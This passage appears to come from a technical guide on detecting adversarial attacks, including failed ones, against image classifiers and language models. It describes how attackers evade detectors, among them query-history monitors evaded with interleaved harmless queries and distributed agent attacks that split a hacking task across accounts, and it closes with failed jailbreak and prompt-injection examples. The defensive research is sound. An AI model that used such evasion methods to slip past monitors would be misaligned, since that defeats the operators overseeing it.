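5. During training, also generate artificial examples at the edge of the network's internal range for real faces, and teach the network to treat them as suspicious. This narrows the range of pictures that it accepts as real.

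On LFW, a collection of face photographs, the detector's AUROC was at least 99.7% for each of eight gradient attacks. On CelebA-HQ, which has sharper pictures and more varied backgrounds, its AUROC ranged from 91.7% to 99.7%. It also had AUROCs of 96.6% and 89.7% on two attacks by generative networks.

Each kind of artificial noise helped with a different attack. A network trained only on single-point noise scored 99.6% on the fast gradient sign method but 64.5% on TIM. One trained only on block noise scored 81.4% and 98.9%, respectively.

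The detector works poorly on kinds of pictures it was not trained on. After training on LFW, it failed to detect attacks on CelebA-HQ faces, so an operator should train it on pictures like those the system will receive.

### Most of the attacks on faces had probably failed

Wang and colleagues measured how often the attacks fooled ArcFace, a face recognition model. The table gives some of their results at the stricter of two matching thresholds. DIM is a gradient attack designed to transfer well between models.

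| ε | Fast gradient sign method | PGD | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 0.01% | 0.24% | 1.72% |
| 10/255 | 0.08% | 34.01% | 87.44% |
| 15/255 | 0.83% | 42.35% | 98.32% |
| 20/255 | 5.17% | 76.76% | 99.80% |

The main detection tests used ε = 5/255, where more than 98% of the attacks of each gradient-based type failed in this measurement. Wang and colleagues saw the low success rate as a reason not to use a smaller ε, but it also makes the study much more valuable for research on failed attacks than they suggest.

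If 2% of the attacks succeed and a detector ranks all of those perfectly but guesses on the rest, its AUROC would be 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 50%, or 51%. The face detector scored at least 91.7%, so it must have recognised many failed attacks if the success rates in the detection tests were similar. Those rates may have been slightly higher, because the detection tests used smaller and more numerous attack steps. Wang and colleagues did not score the detector separately on failed attacks.

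### Train on weak perturbations

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a simple network to detect fast gradient sign attacks at one strength and tested it at others. The table shows the share of attacked faces that the network caught.

| Trained at | Tested at 15/255 | 10/255 | 5/255 | 3/255 | 2/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15/255 | 100% | 81.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
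| 10/255 | 100% | 100% | 66.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 5/255 | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 54.3% | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| 3/255 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.2% | 86.8% | 26.6% |
| 2/255 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 54.1% | 62.0% | 52.5% | 52.9% |

The network trained on attacks of strength 15/255 detected every attack at that strength and none at 5/255 or below. Training at 3/255 worked much better on weak attacks and almost as well on strong ones. A likely explanation is that pictures with strong noise are easy to tell from clean ones, so a network can set the boundary between them far from the clean pictures, which leaves pictures with weaker noise on the clean side.

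Training failed at 1/255 and 2/255. The network trained at 1/255 missed almost all of the strongest attacks and caught about half of the weaker ones, which looks more like guessing than detection.

These figures cover only attacked faces and include no false positive rate, so some of the gain from weaker training could come from flagging more real faces too. An operator who repeats the experiment should set every network to the same false positive rate before comparing them.

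*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) found the same pattern with a small detector network attached to one layer of a classifier. Detectors trained on weak perturbations did reasonably well on strong ones, but those trained on strong perturbations did poorly on weak ones. The paper's summary says that detectors generalise to "similar and weaker adversaries", which is consistent with the face study because "weaker" there refers to the attack method, not the strength of the perturbation. On small colour photographs, detectors trained on a multi-step attack also recognised the fast gradient sign method, while the reverse did not work well.

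One of its results suggests why training a detector on very weak attacks can fail. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on a multi-step attack that changed pixel values by about one brightness step did no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack at three times the strength recognised the weaker version with 78% accuracy. The weak perturbations were therefore detectable, but the detector trained only on them had not learned to detect them. Starting with stronger perturbations and gradually lowering the strength may avoid this problem.

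The training data should also include failed attacks, labelled as attacks. If a developer keeps only successful attacks, the weakest ones will come mostly from pictures with narrow margins, and an internal detector may learn to recognise narrow margins instead of perturbations.

### Estimate the noise and subtract it

Feature squeezing simplifies a picture and checks whether the prediction changes. A related method keeps the part that the simplification removed and examines it. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained a denoiser, a network that cleans up pictures, for this purpose:

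1. Collect pairs of clean and attacked pictures.
2. Train the denoiser to turn each attacked picture back into its clean original.
3. Run a classifier on the result, and penalise the denoiser if the cleaned picture gets a different prediction from the original.
4. Add the estimated noise to the clean original, and penalise the denoiser if this does not reproduce the prediction for the attacked picture.
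5. For a new picture, subtract the denoiser's output from the input. The difference is the estimated perturbation.

The two penalties matter because even a tiny pixel error can preserve much of an attack's effect. A denoiser trained only to match pixels came closer to the clean originals, but only 42.8% of its cleaned pictures got the same label as the original. The full method, which added training on cropped and recombined pictures, reached 85.7%. Its noise estimates reproduced the attacked picture's label 80.4% of the time.

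To use this for detection, a defender can run the denoiser on many clean pictures, record the size and texture of what it removes, and flag inputs where the removed part is unusual. The defender needs the clean pictures for comparison because a denoiser removes some real detail from every picture.

Gong and colleagues trained the denoiser only on successful attacks, then tested it on weakened ones. They added between 0% and 100% of each perturbation to the clean picture, in steps of 20%, and some of these partial perturbations were too weak to fool the classifier. Across the range, the noise estimates closely tracked the effect of the true perturbation on the predictions. Below 40%, the simpler denoiser estimated the size of the noise more accurately.

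This shows that an estimate can capture a failed attack, but it isn't a detection rate, because the experiment did not set a threshold or count false alarms. In a separate test with equal numbers of attacked, randomly noisy and clean pictures, denoising raised the classifier's accuracy from 63.1% to 89.1%. A defender could therefore denoise suspicious pictures instead of rejecting them, so a false alarm wouldn't block an innocent user's picture.

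### Compare activity across layers

An attack turns a small change in the pixels into a large change in the model's answer, so the change has to grow somewhere inside the network. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured where this happens in image classifiers by comparing the internal activity for each clean picture with the activity for an altered copy, across 12 combinations of dataset and model.

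They used harmless changes such as cropping, flipping and random noise to set a limit on normal growth for each step from one layer to the next. Growth exceeded the limit in at least one step for 3.6% of harmless changes and 87.5% of attacks. On average, the largest single-step increase accounted for 70% of an attack's total growth.

In deployment there is no clean copy to compare with. Yun and colleagues therefore use two indirect checks, which need only clean pictures for training:

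1. Train small networks to reconstruct the activity of several earlier layers from the activity of the last one.
2. For a new picture, measure the reconstruction error at each layer. The first score is high when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers.
3. Make slightly altered copies of the picture, using alterations tuned to leave predictions for clean pictures nearly unchanged. The second score is high when the prediction changes a lot relative to the internal activity.
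4. Express each score as a number of standard deviations from the typical clean picture, using its rank among clean pictures. Square both numbers and add them.
5. Flag the picture if the total exceeds a threshold chosen on separate clean pictures.

If $e_1, \dots, e_K$ are the errors at $K$ layers, the first score is

$$(\ln K - H)\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k\Big)$$

The softmax formula, which also turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities, converts the errors into shares that add up to 1. $H$ is the entropy of these shares. If there are four layers and every error is 1, the shares are equal, so the first factor and the score are both zero. If one error rises to 4, that layer's share becomes 87%. The first factor is then 0.86, the second is 0.56, and the score is 0.48.

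The combined detector's AUROC on ImageNet photographs was 97.6% for the fast gradient sign method, almost 100% for PGD and 91.2% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The networks it adds have about one and a half times as many parameters as the small CIFAR-10 classifier they were compared with.

This comparison used one strength for each of the first two attacks, about 13 brightness steps for the fast gradient sign method and five for PGD. It provides little evidence about weaker perturbations. Yun and colleagues used two strengths in a CIFAR-10 test with an attack designed to evade the detector. At a 5% false positive rate, the undetected rate was 24.6% at about 2.6 brightness steps and 66.3% at eight. Weaker perturbations also fool the classifier less often, so the lower figure does not mean that they are easier to detect.

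The main results do not give a separate rate for failed attacks either. If the effect of a perturbation grows inside the network but not enough to change the label, the first score may still detect it. The second score gives more weight to uncertain predictions, so it may help when a failed attack has narrowed the margin. But both scores will probably miss a perturbation whose effect dies out in the early layers, though a detector that examines the pixels might find it.

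Changes in the harmless pictures can also raise the false positive rate. A threshold set for a 5% rate gave 5.6% on new pictures of the same kind, but it could flag far too many when the pictures changed severely. Setting a new threshold on the changed pictures brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

### Some perturbations are too sparse to detect

Better training cannot reveal a perturbation that is statistically almost indistinguishable from ordinary variation. A simplified case shows where this limit lies.

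Suppose a detector predicts each of $n$ pixel values from its surroundings. In clean pictures, the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed. An attacker alters each value with probability $k/n$, so $k$ values change on average, and each altered value rises by $\mu$ standard deviations. The total variation distance between clean and attacked pictures, which limits the gap between the true and false positive rates, then satisfies

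$$\mathrm{TV} \leq \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\exp\!\Big(\frac{k^2\,(e^{\mu^2}-1)}{n}\Big) - 1}$$

The derivation starts with the likelihood ratio for one value, which is its probability density under attack divided by its density in a clean picture. The average of the squared ratio over clean pictures is $1 + (k/n)^2(e^{\mu^2}-1)$. The product of these averages over all $n$ values is at most the exponential in the formula.

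For a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, $n$ is 3,072. If an attacker changes about five values by one standard deviation each, the limit is 0.06, so no detector with a 1% false positive rate can catch more than 7% of these attacks. If the attacker changes 500 values by the same amount, a detector can catch the attack by adding up all the errors, because the total rises by about nine standard deviations.

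When faint changes affect fewer than roughly $\sqrt{n}$ values, or 55 here, the altered values can't be distinguished from the others. A sparse perturbation also has to be faint to stay hidden. The largest of 3,072 ordinary errors is usually between three and four standard deviations, so even a single value that is off by ten standard deviations would stand out.

A perturbation this sparse and faint would usually do little harm. In the linear model from the earlier sections, where each weight is 0.05, suppose one standard deviation is two brightness steps. Changing five values by that much lowers the margin by about 0.002, but an attack needs to lower it by 2. The failed attack at ε = 1/255 changes all 3,072 values. This raises the sum of the squared errors by almost ten of its own standard deviations, and the detector can compute that sum without information about which values went up and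 which went down.

Detection is harder with real pictures because their natural noise varies. A clean picture with 12% more noise than expected would have the same sum of squares as that attack, so a detector that measures only the amount of noise would confuse the two. This is a good reason for the detector to learn the texture as well.

### People overlook weak perturbations that work

A human reviewer can also examine the input. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each participant first saw clean and perturbed examples, then judged 50 pictures, which were ten photographs in one clean version and four versions attacked at strengths of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

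Participants recognised more than 80% of the perturbed pictures at a strength of 8/255 and a majority at 4/255, but did poorly at the two lower strengths. People would probably do worse in ordinary use, because the participants knew what to look for, saw several versions of the same photograph, and could expect many perturbed pictures.

The weak perturbations that people overlooked still defeated unprotected classifiers. At a perturbation size of 1/255, attacks cut one bird classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15% and another's from 76.9% to 0.05%. A human check is therefore a poor backup for a detector that misses weak perturbations.

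### What a perturbation can reveal about its source

After a detector flags a picture, an estimate of the noise the attacker added may show how they made the picture. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) estimated this noise by compressing each attacked picture as a JPEG and subtracting the result from the attacked picture. They then trained a network to identify the attack from the difference. The network chose among 17 answers: a patch attack, or one of four other attacks at one of four strengths.

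| What the network saw | Correct attack and strength |
|---|---|
| The true perturbation | 99.4% |
| The JPEG-based estimate | 85.05% |
| The attacked picture itself | 54.8% |
| Guessing | about 6% |

Weak perturbations were harder to identify. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four more low strengths of one attack, accuracy fell to 72.1% with the JPEG-based estimate of the perturbation but was still 97.2% with the true perturbation, so the errors came mainly from the estimate.

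They used only successful attacks, so the 85% figure does not apply to failed ones. The method reads only the pixels, so it might also work on failed attacks, but that needs a separate test. The network also had no option for "not an attack", so it would assign a clean picture to one of the 17 answers. It therefore cannot replace a detector and should run after one. If a website has already compressed the upload, compressing it again may remove very little and give a poor estimate.

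The noise can also carry traces of the model the attacker used to compute it. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked 135 image classifiers that differed in architecture and three other properties: filter size, activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) and the share of weights set to zero. They then used a small network to try to identify the properties from the attack.

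The table shows its average accuracy on those three properties for one architecture at ε = 8/255. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Attack | From the attacked picture | From estimated noise | From true noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| Square, a black-box attack | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

Square searches at random and does not use gradients, so its noise depends less on the details of the model. Attack strength mattered again when the network was given estimated noise. For the fast gradient sign method, accuracy rose from 85.3% at 4/255 to 96.4% at 16/255. Identifying every property at once was much harder, and with estimated PGD noise at 8/255, the network got the architecture and the three other properties all right in 46% of cases.

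Attacks that transferred poorly between models were easier to trace to their source. Yao and colleagues explain that attacks transfer well between models with similar gradients, and that similar gradients make the models hard to tell apart. Perturbations that fail on a defender's model may therefore be the easiest to trace, which would help defenders who collect mismatched perturbations. The paper does not report results for failed attacks separately, so this prediction still needs testing.

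A defender who knows the source model could switch to a different one. A defended model that matched the source had zero accuracy under attack. Changing its activation function raised this to 50.1%, and changing all three properties raised it to 66.3%, with no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. The attacker could respond by switching models too.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that an attacker who designs an attack with a particular detector in mind can usually evade it. A high detection rate on standard attacks is therefore not evidence that the detector will stop such an attacker. The detector's usefulness depends on how many attackers can adapt to it and how hard it is for them to do so.

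In tests by Yun and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, attacks evaded the detector far more often when they targeted it directly. A black-box attack that used only the classifier's outputs beat the undefended classifier 94.5% of the time. With the detector set to a 5% false positive rate, that attack's undetected rate was 2.4%. An attack aimed at the detector's combined score had an undetected rate between 77% and 79%.

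Many attackers cannot practically target the detector. Someone who prepares a perturbation on a substitute model, runs a standard attack library or reuses another person's image may not know the detector exists. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* notes that a service normally has to show users the classifier's output but can keep the detector's output secret. Secrecy helps only until the attacker obtains a copy of the detector or learns about it from the service's responses, so the operator should not rely on it alone.

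Evading a detector can also make it harder to fool the classifier. Yun and colleagues measured the direction each pixel has to move to fool the classifier and the direction that lowers the detector's reconstruction score. The two directions conflicted in 99.8% of the attacks they examined. When they combined the detector with an adversarially trained classifier, less than 7% of attacks aimed at both went undetected. That figure reflects the strength of the classifier as well as the detector.

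Training the detector on attacks designed to evade it also helps. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* reports that such attacks reduced an ordinary detector's accuracy to nearly chance, while the accuracy of a detector trained on them stayed above 70%. The test counted only successful attacks at one very low strength, and a new kind of attack could evade the trained detector more often.

A detector that learned the wrong textures can miss even an attacker who does not adapt to it. A detector trained on gradient noise would probably have missed the blurred and cropped images on the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined. Before relying on a detector, an operator should also test it on the cruder alterations found in the system's own logs.

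An attacker who learns to evade the detector by querying the live service has to start with attempts that are not yet adapted to it. The detector is most likely to catch these early attempts, many of which will fail.

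## Link failed attempts across queries

An attacker who cannot read the model's weights usually has to send many similar inputs before one works. A query-history detector looks for this repetition, so failed attempts are as useful for detection as successful ones.

### Why black-box attacks send so many similar queries

Without the weights, an attacker has to estimate from the model's answers how to change each pixel. If the service returns only a label, most small changes leave it unchanged, so the attacker needs even more queries.

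*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes how an attack called NES works when the model returns only labels. The attacker picks four random points near the current picture, queries 50 slightly different copies of each, and uses the share of copies that get the wanted label in place of the missing score. Each gradient estimate therefore takes 200 queries, and on CIFAR-10 the attack averaged 325,200 queries per success. The boundary attack, which starts from a picture that already has the wanted label and gradually moves it towards the picture the attacker wants to disguise, averaged 14,720 queries. Both attacks aimed for one particular wrong label, which is much harder than causing any error.

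The queries resemble each other because the estimates are accurate only for nearby pictures and the finished picture has to stay close to the original. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet pictures were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pictures.

### How a query-history detector works

Chen and colleagues built what they believe was the first detector to use query history against adversarial examples:

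1. A small network converts each picture into 256 numbers. Its training gives similar numbers to a picture and its shifted, rotated or brightened copies, and different numbers to unrelated pictures.
2. The detector compares the new query with stored queries from the same account and averages the distances to the 50 nearest.
3. It raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold, chosen so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would trigger one.
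4. After an alarm, the service closes the account and clears its stored queries.

NES triggered 6,377 alarms per success, and the boundary attack triggered 288. Both figures equal one alarm per 51 queries, the maximum for this design because it must store 50 queries before it can flag another. The boundary attacker would have needed about 288 accounts to produce one successful adversarial image.

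An attacker with enough accounts can simply continue from the next one. Blacklight, the detector built by Li and colleagues, therefore compares each query with those of all users and rejects every query that matches. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values, it works as follows:

1. Round the pixel values to steps of 50 brightness levels, which removes many faint changes.
2. Put the values in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. This gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
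3. Convert each window into a hash, a random-looking number that is always the same for the same content. A secret value mixed into the calculation prevents attackers from predicting the hashes.
4. Sort the hashes as numbers and keep the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint.
5. Flag the picture if it shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

If two pictures still differ in ten scattered pixel values after rounding, at most 200 of the 3,053 hashes change, because each value belongs to at most 20 windows. About 47 of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint should still match, whereas unrelated pictures share very few.

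The table shows results for five attacks on CIFAR-10. ECO and HopSkipJump are two further black-box attacks.

| Attack | Average queries to first alarm | Median queries to succeed without Blacklight | Attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using scores | 2 | 1,961 | 98.4% |
| NES, labels only | 2 | 6,447 | 98.4% |
| Boundary | 28 | 2,076 | 68.8% |
| ECO | 2 | 760 | 99.6% |
| HopSkipJump | 6 | 957 | 96.4% |

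When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Its false positive rate was below 0.1%. The earlier detector flagged fewer than 2% of the queries in the same attacks, and 78% to 100% of persistent attackers eventually succeeded against it.

A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB, so an operator can keep each day's fingerprints and clear them in a daily reset. An attacker could stop at each rejection and resume after the next reset, but in tests the fastest attack needed 1,092 resets, which would take about three years at one a day.

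Li and colleagues also tested attackers who disguised their queries with random noise. Blacklight still detected every successful attack. Its detection rate for failed attacks fell slowly as the noise increased, but Li and colleagues left out the figures, which defenders need for early warning, because failed attacks were "not of interest".

### A test with a memory of 50 queries

Eykholt and colleagues, who compared failed attacks to failed logins, tested whether a very short memory is enough. They trained two ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one normally and one adversarially. In each of 100 trials per setting, the attacker perturbed a random picture that the model had labelled correctly, using either PGD or Square Attack (a black-box random search) at ε = 8/255.

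In each round of an attack, the attacker queried the model several times and produced one candidate picture, which the detector checked against its memory of the past 50 queries. The attacker won by fooling the model without triggering an alarm, and the defender won by detecting the attack first.

Without a detector, the attacker succeeded in every trial. PGD needed about 7 queries on the ordinary model and 21 on the adversarially trained one, while Square Attack needed about 63 and 72, respectively.

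Eykholt and colleagues then added three detectors in turn. The simplest raised an alarm if two pictures differed by no more than the attack limit at every pixel value. Another used a locality-sensitive hash, which tends to give similar pictures the same code. The last was Blacklight. The table shows how many of the 100 trials the defender won.

| Detector | PGD, ordinary model | PGD, adversarially trained | Square, ordinary model | Square, adversarially trained |
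|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel difference | 65 | 94 | 66 | 76 |
| Locality-sensitive hash | 51 | 87 | 83 | 92 |
| Blacklight | 59 | 93 | 76 | 87 |

With Blacklight and the adversarially trained model, the defender caught PGD in 93 of 100 trials and Square Attack in 87. It usually caught PGD in the second round, after about six queries, and Square Attack around the fourth, after about 22. A result of 87 is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 92%, so the small differences between detectors are weak evidence that one is better than another.

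Adversarial training helped the detectors by making the attacks take longer. On the ordinary model, PGD often succeeded in the first round, before the detector had anything to compare. The PGD results are less realistic than those for Square Attack, because an attacker who has the weights would normally run PGD on a private copy.

An attacker can try to hide by sending harmless pictures between rounds. With 7, 15 and 35 harmless pictures per gap, Blacklight's catches of PGD on the adversarially trained model fell from 93 to 86, 80 and 75. Eykholt and colleagues report that longer gaps gave the attacker almost 100% success, because the harmless pictures push earlier attack queries out of the memory. But the gaps also add many queries. The average Square Attack on that model takes about 15 rounds, and adding 50 harmless pictures per round would bring it to about 780 queries. The attacker also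 has to guess the length of the memory. For a memory of 10,000 queries per user, Chen and colleagues estimated that their best attack would cost about $1,500 per picture at the cloud prices of the time, compared with $20 for the best attack without a detector.

Eykholt and colleagues tested Blacklight for false matches on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 recordings of voice commands, and found none. If the samples are representative, zero matches in 10,000 pictures suggests a false-match rate below about 0.03%. However, a service that takes in bursts of photographs or stills from fixed cameras will receive many more pictures that resemble each other than these collections contain.

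The experiment used only one attacker. Someone with many accounts can send one query from each, so the detector has to compare queries across all users. On a service that receives 1,000 queries a second, a memory of 50 queries would then cover only a twentieth of a second.

Query history also can't help against an attack that someone prepares offline and that works on the first try. Chen and colleagues suggest combining the detector with a model trained to resist transferred attacks. In their test, this training cut the success rate of transferred fast gradient sign attacks from 73.8% to 14.4% but raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

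### Combine weak alarms from the same user

Repetition can also make a weak detector useful. Suppose a detector that examines each query separately flags 5% of attack queries and 0.1% of harmless ones, and that the alarms are independent. If $p$ is the alarm rate per query, the chance of at least $m$ alarms in $n$ queries is

$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

The table shows the results for users who each send 60 queries, roughly the length of the Square Attack on the ordinary model.

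| Alarms required | Attackers flagged | Harmless users flagged | Flagged users among 10 attackers and 10,000 harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5.8% | About 10 attackers and 580 harmless users |
| 2 | 81% | 0.17% | About 8 attackers and 17 harmless users |
| 3 | 58% | 0.003% | About 6 attackers and usually no harmless users |

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, flagging users after a single alarm flags nearly 6% of harmless users. Requiring two alarms prevents about 97% of those false flags and still catches four out of five attackers.

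Real alarms are unlikely to be independent. A harmless user whose camera produces unusual noise may trigger many alarms, so the share of harmless users who trigger at least two could be far higher than 0.17%. Queries from the same attacker are also alike, so a detector may flag most of one attacker's queries and none of another's. In the extreme case, it flags every query from 5% of attackers and no queries from the rest. The average rate per query is still 5%, but the detector finds only 5% of attackers, however many queries they send. An evaluator should therefore measure alarm rates on whole sequences of queries from attackers and from real users.

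Accumulating alarms across queries helps only if the detector flags attack queries more often than harmless ones. If it flags failed attacks and clean images at the same rate, a high alarm count indicates only heavy use of the service.

### Look for a pattern in the scores

Harmless queries can also resemble each other, so loosening the similarity threshold to catch more attacks also increases false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* calls this trade-off fundamental to similarity-based detectors.

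Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, reduce false alarms by also checking whether the model's scores show a trend across successive queries. They expect the scores for stills from a fixed camera to vary without a trend. An attacker's scores tend to drift because the attacker uses each answer to choose the next query. The defender can use the scores even if the service shows users only labels.

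The method has two stages:

1. Group similar queries using randomised fingerprints, with a loose threshold that accepts some false matches.
2. Once a group contains at least 15 queries, list the score each one received for the class that the model predicted for the first.
3. Test whether scores close together in the list are correlated, and flag the group if the p-value is below 0.025. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the order were random.

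Steps 2 and 3 make up the second stage. They use the Ljung–Box test, whose statistic for a list of $n$ scores is

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between scores $k$ places apart, and $h$ is the largest gap tested. Suppose the score falls by the same amount with every query and the test compares only neighbouring scores. For 15 queries, $\hat\rho_1$ is 0.8 and $Q$ is 11.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.0006 and triggers an alarm. For five queries, $\hat\rho_1$ is 0.4 and $Q$ is 1.4, which gives a p-value of 0.24 and triggers no alarm. The test therefore needs a fairly long run of attempts to detect even a perfectly steady fall.

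Lee and colleagues ran it on 50-query sequences, 100 of each kind. The attack sequences came from five black-box methods. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged. The tuned version of Blacklight was adjusted for overall accuracy.

| Data and detector | Attacks | Random pictures | One picture with random noise | Camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blacklight | 100 | 0 | 97 | 100 |
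| CIFAR-10, tuned Blacklight | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, two-stage method | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, Blacklight | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| ImageNet, tuned Blacklight | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, two-stage method | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blacklight's default settings flagged nearly every sequence of camera stills, so the earlier result of zero false matches depended heavily on the pictures used. Tuning Blacklight removed the false alarms, but it then missed about half of the attacks. The two-stage method separated the groups perfectly, although a harmless camera could still produce a steady trend in scores, for example as daylight fades.

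The second stage delays detection. In a separate test, the two-stage method needed an average of up to 20 queries to identify attacks on CIFAR-10 and up to 45 on ImageNet, far more than Blacklight usually needs. An attack that succeeds within 15 similar queries would escape detection.

Attackers can also target the fingerprints. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by changing one randomly chosen pixel value in every window-length stretch of the picture, or about 150 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. The changes were large enough to survive the rounding, so they altered most of the hashes. Lee and colleagues' own fingerprints use coarser rounding and more randomness. An existing attack for evading query-history detectors never succeeded against these fingerprints within 50,000 queries.

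Such results need independent testing. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues re-examined three other recent detectors whose developers had reported no successful attacks, and found weaknesses in all of them. They recommend measuring the false alarm rate, trying several perturbation limits, and designing an attack for each detector. They also recommend repeating each attack from different random starting points, because a patient attacker can wait for the memory to clear and start again.

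### Link prompts from different accounts

Query history is harder to use with text. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, point out that attackers can reword prompts freely, so the detector has to compare meanings. Harmless users also send many similar requests, so the detector also has to check whether a group of similar prompts is harmful.

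Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a detector that does both:

1. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the request and its conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The request joins the nearest existing cluster, or starts a new one if none is close.
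3. Each cluster stores its suspicious requests from all accounts, without duplicates.
4. A language model reads the most suspicious requests together if the new one looks suspicious enough, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold. It then decides whether to allow the new request.

Five requests that each score 0.4 might pass a monitor that checks them separately, but their total of 2.0 could trigger a review. Adding scores this way is similar to counting weak alarms, except that the evidence can come from several accounts.

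Brown and colleagues tested the detector on attackers who split a hacking task across accounts so that each part looked like ordinary engineering work. A standard monitor caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack. The new detector caught them 30% earlier in the attack and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

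During two months of testing by people trying to defeat it, the detector also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. This result is the most relevant to failed attempts, since people usually write variants after earlier versions fail. Sabolić and colleagues later reported that grouping similar prompts stopped unmodified iterative attacks but not attackers who adapted.

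### Compare a batch of prompts with normal traffic

A defender can also test whether a whole batch of prompts differs from normal traffic, without finding individual prompts that match. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) uses this approach to detect attackers who try to copy a language model by collecting its answers.

Their detector converts each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy between the new batch and a batch of normal prompts:

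$$D = \bar{k}_{NN} + \bar{k}_{TT} - 2\,\bar{k}_{NT}$$

The first two terms are the average similarity between prompts within the normal batch and within the test batch. The last average is the similarity between prompts from different batches. If all three averages are 0.60, $D$ is zero. If the within-batch averages are 0.60 and 0.62 but the cross-batch average is only 0.58, $D$ is 0.06.

The defender sets the threshold without any attack examples, by repeatedly comparing normal batches with each other and taking the 95th percentile of the results. The detector then compares each new batch of 1,500 prompts with 20 normal batches and raises an alarm if the average $D$ exceeds the threshold. In tests on 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, 0.3% of harmless batches triggered an alarm. This is well below the 5% one might expect from a 95th-percentile threshold, probably because averaging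 20 comparisons removes much of the random variation.

| Attacker's share of the batch | Attacker's prompts | Batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 59.0% |
| 10% | 150 | 93.7% |
| 25% | 375 | 100% |

Detection improves quickly between 5% and 10% because $D$ grows with the square of the attacker's share of the batch. $D$ measures the squared distance between the batch's average position and normal. If the attacker's share is $\rho$, the average moves only $\rho$ times as far as it would in a batch made up entirely of attacks. The expected signal is therefore 1/400 of the full signal at 5% and 1/100 at 10%.

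These figures come from attempts to copy a model, so they do not show how well the method would detect jailbreaks. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, applies a similar test to a language model's internal activity while it processes a batch of prompts. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard batch tests, but the abstract gives no detection rates. An alarm from Liu and colleagues' detector applies only to the batch as a whole, whereas this test also identifies which features of the activity differ from normal, which could help an investigator find the prompts responsible.

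The choice of batch largely determines whether an operator can detect a few failed attempts. Sixty attack prompts make up 4% of a batch of 1,500, but only 0.006% of a million prompts from all users. Testing each account separately raises the share of attack prompts, but the results are noisier because each test has fewer prompts. An attacker can remove that advantage by spreading the prompts over many accounts, so an operator may also need to test groups of related accounts.

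## Detect failed jailbreaks and prompt injections in language models

Grouping prompts across users helps only if something about those prompts distinguishes them from harmless ones. A language model's reply often doesn't reveal an attack, because a failed attack can produce the same reply as a harmless prompt.

### What failure looks like in text

| Attack attempt | Typical reply | Evidence in the reply |
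|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak asks for malware and the model refuses | "I can't help with that." | A refusal, which could also follow a plain request for malware or a harmless request that the model misjudged |
| An email contains a hidden instruction and the model ignores it | An accurate summary of the email | None |
| A working jailbreak surrounds a request for a pancake recipe | A pancake recipe | Usually none |

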